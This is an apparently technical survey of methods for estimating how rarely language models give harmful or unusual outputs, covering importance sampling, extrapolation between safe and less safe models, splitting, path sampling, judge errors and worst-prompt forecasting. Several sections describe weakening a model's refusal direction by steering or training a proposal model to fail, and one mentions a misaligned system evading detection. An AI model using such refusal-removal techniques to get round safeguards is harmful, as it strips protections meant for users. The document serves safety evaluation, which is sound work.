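Repeated sampling also changed which models looked safest. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

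Some of these harmful answers may be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, then 63% of requests that the model always answered safely would still show at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is better than that. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged answer, so if the judge's error rate is the same for every request, it can be at most about two in 100,000. Mistakes by an equally reliable judge could account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

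The percentages give the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output. A developer also needs to know the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single output sampled from a fixed prompt shows the behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. By the rule of three, ruling out a probability of one in a million would take three million samples per prompt, and a test set has hundreds of prompts.

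### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a different model, the proposal model, which fails often. It then corrects for the difference between the proposal model and the model being tested.

Let t(x) be the probability that the model under test, or target model, writes output x. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

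p = Σ t(x) × h(x)

Now let s(x) be the probability that the proposal model writes x. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ s(x) × [t(x) / s(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw k outputs from the proposal model and calculate

estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ [t(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each output x is weighted by t(x)/s(x), its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. If the proposal model is 5,000 times as likely as the target to produce a particular harmful output, that output counts 1/5,000 as much as a failure sampled directly from the target. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the target can.

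Suppose a customer asks the appliance shop about the recalled heater, and the shop's model gives a dangerous reply, worded in one of two ways, once in 10,000 attempts.

| Reply | Target model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, wording A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Dangerous, wording B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Safe | 99.99% | 50% | about 2, multiplied by h = 0 |

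Out of 1,000 replies from the proposal model, about 500 are dangerous. Giving each of these a weight of 0.0002 produces an estimate of 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million replies to be as precise.

This proposal is ideal in one respect, because it makes both dangerous wordings more common by the same factor. Suppose a different proposal writes wording A half the time and wording B only once in 100,000 replies. The weight of A is then 0.00004 and the weight of B is 8. In 99% of tests with 1,000 replies, B never appears and the estimate is about two in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining tests, B appears once and the estimate is about 80 times the true value. These errors cancel out over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will probably underestimate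 the risk by a factor of five. The tester couldn't detect the problem from the sample, because about half the replies would be dangerous and all of those would have the same weight.

Long outputs make uneven weights more likely, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal gives each token of a harmful output 90% of the probability the target gives it, the weight is 194 after 50 tokens and about 1.4 billion after 200.

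### Choosing the less safe model

The best possible proposal would produce only harmful outputs, with the same relative probabilities as the target. Sampling from it efficiently requires already having a way to find those outputs, so Angell and colleagues approximate it with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations along a direction associated with a trait. For harmful requests, they weaken the direction associated with refusal.

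Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but they resemble the target's own failures less, so the weights become more uneven. To keep the proposal closer to the target, the tester can blend the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models, or use the steered model only for the opening tokens and let the original model finish. After the switch, the proposal and target give the same next-token probabilities, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight.

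Angell and colleagues chose the settings by generating trial outputs under many combinations and weighting the harmful ones by how likely they are under the target. They then picked the combination that made these weighted outputs most probable. They did this on 10% of the requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them.

### Savings and limits

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from up to 1,000 proposal samples with the rate in 10,000 ordinary samples. Importance sampling was about as accurate as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples. It also worked for two subtler faults, sycophancy and made-up facts, and helped most when the fault was rare.

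They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At the upper end of the saving, 500 samples are as informative as 10,000 ordinary ones, which would contain one harmful output on average. Such an estimate can therefore give the right order of magnitude, but not much more. If the same saving held for probabilities of one in a million, matching three million ordinary samples would still take at least 150,000 samples per prompt.

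The reference rates are also too rough to check smaller estimates. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000, and a rate measured from 10,000 samples cannot fall between zero and one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful outputs out of the comparison, so the comparison does not test whether the method works for the rarest failures.

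An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a similar prompt. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimate rose from five in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording.

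No practical number of samples could confirm the figure of five in a trillion, and it could be far too low if the proposal rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give. But ordinary sampling confirms that a request's wording affects how often the model answers harmfully. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of 100 original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. Estimating the failure rate of a whole service therefore requires sampling prompts as well as answers.

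The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests and on models that do not reason before answering, though they sketch how to extend it to multi-turn conversations and to models that do reason first.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also use a less safe model without calculating any weights. Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire, mix a safe model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions. They measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate how often the safe model would comply.

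The mixing takes place in the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. A number α sets the proportions, with α = 0 for the less safe model and α = 1 for the original. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start near the original, at α = 0.95, and move towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05. Draw 10 outputs at each step, and stop when at least half of them comply.
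2. Go back towards the original, drawing between 13 and 100 outputs at each step, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and read off its value at α = 1.

Suppose 10% of outputs comply at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold over this step of 0.1, so extending the line gives a predicted rate of one in 100,000 at α = 1. The tester gets this estimate without seeing the original model fail.

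Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. They measured how well the method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many outputs.

This test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, not whether its estimated rates are accurate. A method that underestimated every rate by a factor of 100 would score just as well. The test also needs a nearly perfect judge, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 100,000 would put 63% of the harmless cases in the wrong group.

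The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the proposal close to the target. Importance sampling might have done better with a tuned proposal.

Importance sampling is correct on average for any suitable proposal, but extrapolation depends on the line staying straight. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight-line pattern empirically and warn that it may break in other settings. Small errors in the slope also grow with the distance extrapolated. In the example above, a 20% error would change the prediction by a factor of more than six. The pattern could also break if the original model has a second way of failing, unrelated to refusal. If that failure occurred once in 10,000 outputs at every value of α, it would barely affect the points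 at 10% and 1%, but the true rate at α = 1 would be 11 times the predicted rate.

### Training a model to fail

Steering can change a model only in limited ways. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the proposal model's weights to make a chosen event common. They start from a formula for the error of importance sampling. Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the target's and the proposal's distributions over failures alone. With k samples,

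(standard error / p)² = (1/k) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large if the proposal seldom fails, and the second is large if its failures are distributed very differently from the original model's. In the shop example, the good proposal has r = 0.5 and χ² = 0, so the bracket equals 1. The bad proposal has the same r, but its χ² is about 32,000, so the bracket is about 64,000. For ordinary sampling, the bracket is about 1/p, or 10,000. A proposal that fails half the time can therefore need over six times as many samples as ordinary sampling to reach the same precision.

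Iterative unalignment tries to reduce both terms. In each round, the algorithm samples a batch of outputs from the current proposal, then adjusts the proposal's weights to increase a score that tends to go with the failure, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the target. This objective has the same form as the one in KL-regularized training for mild optimization, except that it rewards failure. The algorithm raises the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After 300 rounds, the tester freezes the proposal and draws new outputs from it for the estimate.

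Without the score, the training algorithm could learn only from actual failures, and there would be almost none at first. The score does not have to define the failure exactly. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the probability of a delete command. Some outputs with that command would be harmless, so sampling them would be wasteful, but it would not bias the estimate. A score that missed some kinds of deletion would be worse, because the proposal could then sample them too rarely, as the bad proposal did with wording B.

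Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular word in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At every position, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. For each of about a million ordinary outputs, the researchers added up the target word's probabilities until the word first appeared or the output ended. The average of these sums is an accurate reference rate, even for a word that never occurs in the outputs.

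In a test on GPT-2 Small, iterative unalignment estimated how often rare words appear in 50-token outputs. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Including training, iterative unalignment still used about 950 times less compute.

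The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When the output had to contain three given words in a given order, the largest saving in computation, after subtracting training, was 35-fold. When the words could come in any order, it was 11-fold. For the most common of these combinations, training used far more computation than it saved. Estimates were also less accurate for Gemma-2 2B, the larger model tested, than for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues did not test harmful answers, which would first require finding a suitable score.

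### Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

The methods above make failures more common by changing the model. Splitting leaves the model unchanged and draws more samples from partial outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Suppose a failure requires six steps, and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened. The whole failure then has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester starts 1,000 outputs, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses each one when it is clear whether the first step has happened. It has happened in about 100 of them. The tester drops the others, replaces each survivor with ten copies, and gives each copy a tenth of the survivor's weight. The model then continues each copy independently to the next step.

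After six steps and five rounds of copying, about 100 outputs have failed. Each has a weight of 1/1,000 × 0.1⁵, or one in 100 million. Their weights add up to one in a million, which is the right answer.

Each step contributes a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six steps add up to 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of about 23%. If the steps are equally long, the model generates as much text as in 1,000 complete outputs. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million outputs for the same precision.

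This saving depends on the tester recognizing the steps, and on all partial outputs at the same step being about equally likely to lead to a failure. Suppose only one in 100 of the partial outputs that pass the first step can ever lead to a failure. In 37% of tests, none of the 100 that pass can do so, and the estimate will be zero however many copies the tester makes. If the failure instead depends on a single word with a probability of one in a million, there are no intermediate steps to use.

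### Weighted ensembles

Real outputs seldom come with clearly marked steps. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting from molecular simulation. At regular intervals, the algorithm sorts partial outputs into groups with similar prospects. It then copies outputs in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number of outputs but keeps its total weight. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it much noisier.

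Liu and colleagues tried several ways of grouping partial stories from a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 outputs. The best method, which grouped the stories first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by toxicity score from the start was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's opening words how toxic it will become. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

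They also report that the best versions' average estimates were within 1% to 4% of the reference rate. However, the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its own standard error is about 28%. The spread between runs is more informative. Even for the best version, it was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

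On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensembles came closer to the reference rates than Angell and colleagues' method did with the same 1,024 samples. But these failures were not very rare. For disinformation and harassment, with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, estimates from ordinary sampling would have varied no more between runs than those from the best weighted ensemble. For illegal goods, at 0.25%, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied less than half as much as those from ordinary sampling would have, although that comparison is based on five runs.

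Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues drew samples to estimate how often a story exceeded a high toxicity threshold, then reused the samples for a lower threshold. Estimates from methods with a specialized proposal were about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely produced the milder stories. The weighted ensembles that used internal activations stayed within about 2% of the reference. A developer who later decides that another kind of answer is harmful could therefore reuse old samples.

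### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo combines splitting with a changed model. Like splitting, it keeps a population of partial outputs and copies the promising ones, but it judges them with a "twist function", which ideally gives the probability that a partial output will end in a failure. The algorithm also uses this function to make promising next tokens more likely. It then uses importance weights to correct for both the copying and the changed token probabilities. With a perfect twist function, it would sample failures in proportion to their probability under the target model.

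A perfect twist function would also give the failure probability, which is its value before the first token. In practice, a second model has to learn an approximation. If its only training signal is whether the finished output failed, it needs examples of failures, which are hard to find when failures are rare.

The available tests are discouraging. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, twisted sequential Monte Carlo was only about half as efficient as ordinary sampling because its estimates varied so much between runs. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method was about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, so this prompt was hard for both. Yang and colleagues tried a version that looked two tokens ahead instead of learning a twist function. On ten events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a million, it was 0.87 times as efficient as ordinary sampling,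 because repeated copying left it with many near-duplicates of a few partial outputs.

### Sampling whole paths

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies rare outputs using a series of increasingly distorted versions of the output distribution. Each version multiplies an output's probability by an exponential function of some score, just as the tilted policy does with proxy reward. A slight tilt makes moderately unusual outputs common, and a stronger one does the same for extreme outputs.

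The algorithm samples from these distributions by repeatedly editing an existing output, because nobody can sample from them directly. For each edit, it cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change according to its score. The acceptance rule ensures that, after enough edits, outputs appear with their tilted probabilities. The algorithm then increases the tilt and continues from the current output. A statistical method from chemistry combines the samples from all the tilts and recovers the original probabilities.

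Dorman and colleagues applied this method to an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could detect with the same number of tokens. Some estimates for the rarest outputs still changed by nearly 100% when the number of edits doubled, so they may be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

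The basic form of this method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model that lets them supply the start of a reply. But it needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, as a readability index does. If every safe output scores zero, the tilt can't favour those closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute score in such cases.

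Even with a suitable score, the algorithm may miss very rare events. Yang and colleagues gave it a smooth score for their word-appearance events and slightly more computing time than iterative unalignment. The algorithm gave good estimates at one in 1,600 and reasonable ones at one in 87,000, but it never found any of the three rarer words. They did not tune the amount of tilt for each word, and doing so might improve the results.

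The table compares the rarest events for which researchers have checked each method's estimates against a reference rate.

| Method | What the tester needs | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000, harmful answers |
| Path between two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version of the model and the logits of both | About 1 in 100,000, for sorting requests only |
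| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a score that training can increase | About 1 in a billion, single words |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A score for partial outputs, and preferably internal activations | About 1 in 80,000, toxic stories |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs and a smooth score | About 1 in 87,000, single words |

### Do the samplers find the right failures?

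An importance sampling estimate is reliable only if the proposal's failures resemble the target's own. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using a billion responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. The researchers searched the responses for seven behaviours that a program can recognize, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, and built 21 tasks in which the behaviour's probability ranges from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Even the rarest behaviours appear hundreds of times, so the researchers could compare each sampler's examples with real ones.

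No method produced examples that closely resembled the real ones while using few model runs. Methods that only steered the model or gave it a new system prompt stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, when their examples were still very different from the real ones. Fine-tuning on real examples caught up with these methods after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the earlier training methods tested, including learning a twist function, was more efficient than this simple fine-tuning.

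One task was to find responses that swear while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", which the model does about once in 18,000 attempts. The divergence between real and sampled examples was 3 nats for fine-tuning, 25 for the best system prompt and 50, the benchmark's cap, for steering. At 25 nats, a typical real example is about 70 billion times less likely among the sampled examples than among the real ones. The steered model mostly wrote gibberish with a swear word in it.

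Fine-tuning took 3.7 million model runs on this task. By then, ordinary sampling had produced about 200 genuine examples, enough to estimate the probability to within about 7%. A tester who only wanted the probability would not need the fine-tuned model, though it could still be useful for studying how the failure happens.

These results seem to conflict with the savings that Angell and colleagues found from steering. The difference may be due to the behaviours tested. Steering can weaken refusal fairly cleanly, and a model that stops refusing may answer much as it would have in its rare lapses. The benchmark's tasks include mentioning goblins and repeating a word, which may have no comparable steering direction. Xun and colleagues did find that the success of steering depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity.

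The methods also did poorly in a few tests on models with about 30 billion parameters. They did even worse on two behaviours that a language model had to judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, although neither was especially rare. The benchmark doesn't cover weighted ensembles, iterative unalignment or path sampling. It also provides only a yes-or-no label for whether each response shows the behaviour, so it excludes methods that need a graded score.

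### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these methods rely on something to decide which outputs are failures. If that judge makes mistakes, a tester measures

flagged rate = true rate × share of failures caught + safe share × false-positive rate

Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one safe output in 1,000. The flagged rate is then 0.001001, and only about one flagged output in 1,000 is a real failure. Making the model completely safe would only lower the flagged rate to 0.001, and nobody would notice the difference. Drawing more samples only measures the judge's mistakes more precisely.

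The tester could try to subtract the false-positive rate, but would have to know it very precisely. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million, if it is one in 1,000, takes about a billion outputs that the tester already knows to be safe.

The judge's false alarms also affect importance sampling, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's outputs. In the shop example, half of the good proposal's 1,000 replies are safe, each with a weight of about 2. With the same judge, 39% of tests would include at least one false alarm. One false alarm adds about 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is about 20 times the true rate of one in 10,000.

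But here the tester can address the problem by having a person read any flagged reply with an unusually large weight. Real failures in this example have a weight of 0.0002, so a flagged reply with a weight of 2 stands out. The tester should not discard such replies automatically, because a real failure that the proposal seldom produces also has a large weight. For example, wording B had a weight of 8 under the bad proposal and accounted for most of the danger.

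Weighted ensembles and path sampling also estimate the flagged rate. If they use the judge's score as a guide, they draw more samples from outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Extrapolation is less sensitive to a constant false-positive rate because it uses mixtures in which failures are common. For example, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 changes a measured compliance rate of 1% by only a tenth of its value. The extrapolated line may then predict a rate far below the judge's error rate, but nobody could check that prediction with the same judge.

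Missed failures usually distort an estimate less. A judge that catches half of them halves the estimate, which matters little if the estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Missing one kind of failure completely is much worse, because then no sampling method can reveal it. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that evade detection.

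Yang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing events that a program can check exactly, as did Xun and colleagues in their main tests. This makes their reference rates trustworthy, but detecting the failures that matter most for safety usually requires a judge.

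## Estimating failure rates across many prompts and at deployment scale

An elicitation probability describes a single prompt, but a popular model answers many different prompts, and slightly rewording a prompt can change how often the model fails by orders of magnitude. To predict how often a deployed model will fail, testers have to sample prompts as well as answers. The prompts that cause failures may be too rare to appear in any test, and the test prompts may differ from the ones users send. Researchers have made more progress on the first problem than on the second.

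### A random prompt with a fixed answer

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the randomness of answers in order to study the randomness of prompts. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. The tester specifies a distribution D of prompts and a property C that an output either has or lacks, and wants to know

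failure rate = probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model and x is a prompt drawn from D

The appliance shop's model has this kind of failure. It fails only when a customer quotes an old catalogue number, so sampling more answers to ordinary emails would never reveal the problem.

In the experiments, a "failure" occurs when the model outputs one particular target token as its next token. Wu and Hilton, who work at the Alignment Research Center, used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight prompt distributions. These included strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, random Spanish words, fragments of Python code and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with true rates between one in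 a billion and one in 100,000.

Each estimation method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many ordinary samples, a tester has a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million token at least once.

### Searching for prompts that fail

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of outputs. Both draw prompts from a distorted distribution:

new prompt probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / T)

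This is the formula for the tilted policy, with a temperature T in place of β. The score measures how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) scores possible tokens at each prompt position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit. It samples higher-scoring tokens more often and updates the scores after each batch of prompts. The method struggles when tokens matter only in combination, for instance if the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.

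Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt by the target's logit, so it can detect such combinations. Like the path sampling of Dorman and colleagues, it takes a random walk, repeatedly editing a text and accepting or rejecting each change. In MHIS, each edit replaces one token, and the gradient guides the choice of replacement. This step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any search for bad prompts can become an importance sampler, as long as the tester can calculate the weights.

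### Extrapolating from internal activations

The other two methods do not need a prompt that produces the target. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to its activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the target has the highest logit.

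Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each of the model's final activation vectors before the logits into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs the component from each prompt with the remainder from every other prompt. From 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

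Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is unusually large on one prompt in 10,000, independently of the other. The true rate is then one in 100 million. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 have a large first part and about 6.6 have a large second part, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part produces about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors. About 43 of them have two large parts, so the estimated rate is also one in 100 million.

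The estimate is wrong if the parts are not independent. If the same unusual prompts make both parts large, the true rate in this example could be as high as one in 10,000. QLD uses a direction that makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Pairing also doesn't help if the target depends on only one of the parts. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests the independence assumption is the main problem.

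### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into typical multiplicative errors, so a figure of 5 means estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (search by random walk) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| ITGIS (search token by token) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| QLD (pairing activations) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
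| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best at every model size. ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The ranking also varied between prompt distributions. On Spanish words, ITGIS beat MHIS at all three sizes.

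The comparison gives importance sampling one advantage, because the search methods drew a fresh set of prompts for each target token, whereas QLD used one set for all 256 tokens. A tester with a long list of possible failures could therefore run QLD with a small fraction of the compute.

All of these errors are also smaller than a tester would see in practice. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting that curve requires the true rates of other tokens, which a tester who needs estimates is unlikely to know.

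### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't need an example of the failure. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a 256-bit value that looks random. Finding a prompt that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the outputs as random, we can immediately estimate the probability of that output as one in 2²⁵⁶.

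The Alignment Research Center team also wants to use the estimates in training. If an estimate is a smooth function of a model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. A method that doesn't need examples of the failure might reduce failures that adversarial training cannot. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives this as the reason the team did not try more advanced sampling methods.

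QLD doesn't achieve this goal, because it only recombines activations from prompts that the tester has sampled. If a secret phrase activates a part of the network that is otherwise inactive, none of the sampled activations will show it. A method would have to analyse the weights themselves to catch this.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the probability of rare events in a very simple kind of network without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer's weights transform them, along with higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. In one test, it estimated the probability that a signal near the end of the network would exceed a threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, its typical error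 was below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. That many samples would usually include no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

However, the method depends on these networks having random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation does not account for. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as an open problem and suggest that solving it may require access to a model's training history.

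### Splitting activations instead of text

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, take a middle course. They apply splitting to activations instead of partial outputs. Their method, GA-AMLS, works as follows:

1. Run the model on sample prompts, record the final activations and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. Draw a population of artificial activations from that distribution. Score each by how close the target's logit comes to beating every other logit.
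3. Discard the lowest-scoring ones and copy the survivors. Move each copy at random, guided by the fitted distribution, but reject any move that takes its score below the cutoff.
4. Repeat with higher cutoffs until the target wins, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Activations vary continuously, so the algorithm can approach the target gradually, which is hard to do by swapping words. But some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, and the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. On hexadecimal strings, the method produced some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails.

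### Why the best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's models and prompts, but they scored the raw estimates without applying the adjustment that requires knowing the true rates. The result depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates.

Wu and Hilton's main score is the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true rate and q the estimate,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

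Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.3 − 1, or 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses with an adjustable parameter α. At α = 2 the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, and at α = 1.5 a tenfold error in either direction scores about 3.0. A small constant in their formula keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

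Suppose method A always estimates ten times too high, while method B is exactly right for half the tokens and ten times too low for the rest.

| | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 (equal penalties) | 3.0 | 1.5 | B |
| α = 2 (underestimates cost more) | 1.4 | 3.4 | A |

The same reversal happened in the experiments. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, GA-AMLS beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD beat GA-AMLS, because QLD tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their earlier lead depended partly on the adjustment.

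Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious safety audit may prefer a method that overestimates. That is reasonable if the method overestimates reliably, but researchers have observed QLD's bias only in small models with artificial prompts. A tester who fears underestimates could instead multiply the less biased estimate by a stated safety factor, so that whoever decides on a release can see the margin.

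The true rates are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that the estimation methods' errors varied far more than this between tokens. But the uncertainty in the true rates will grow for anyone testing these methods on rarer events.

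### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Choosing one token is a long way from giving a dangerous answer, and Wu and Hilton note that a developer could simply block a dangerous token. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study complete answers from commercial models. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test, then forecast how bad the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. They forecast three quantities:

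- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts in the deployment.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n prompts once.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

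score = −ln(−ln p)

For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score becomes a straight line at high scores. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. About one prompt in n exceeds the worst-query risk for n prompts, so the forecast comes from solving

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

where a and b describe the fitted line.

For example, suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth worst has one in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the line passes exactly through these two points, which represent the top 0.1% and the top 1% of prompts. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a deployment with 100,000 prompts, ln(1/n) is −11.51, so

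score = (−11.51 + 19.52) / −5.68 = −1.41

Converting back, −ln p is e^1.41, or about 4.1, and p is about 1.7%.

| Number of prompts | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

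The same line gives the other two quantities. About one prompt in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. The aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts would be about 12%, compared with 1.7% from the worst prompt alone. Scaling up the average elicitation probability of the 1,000 tested prompts would give only about 2%, because most of the forecast risk comes from prompts too rare to appear in the test.

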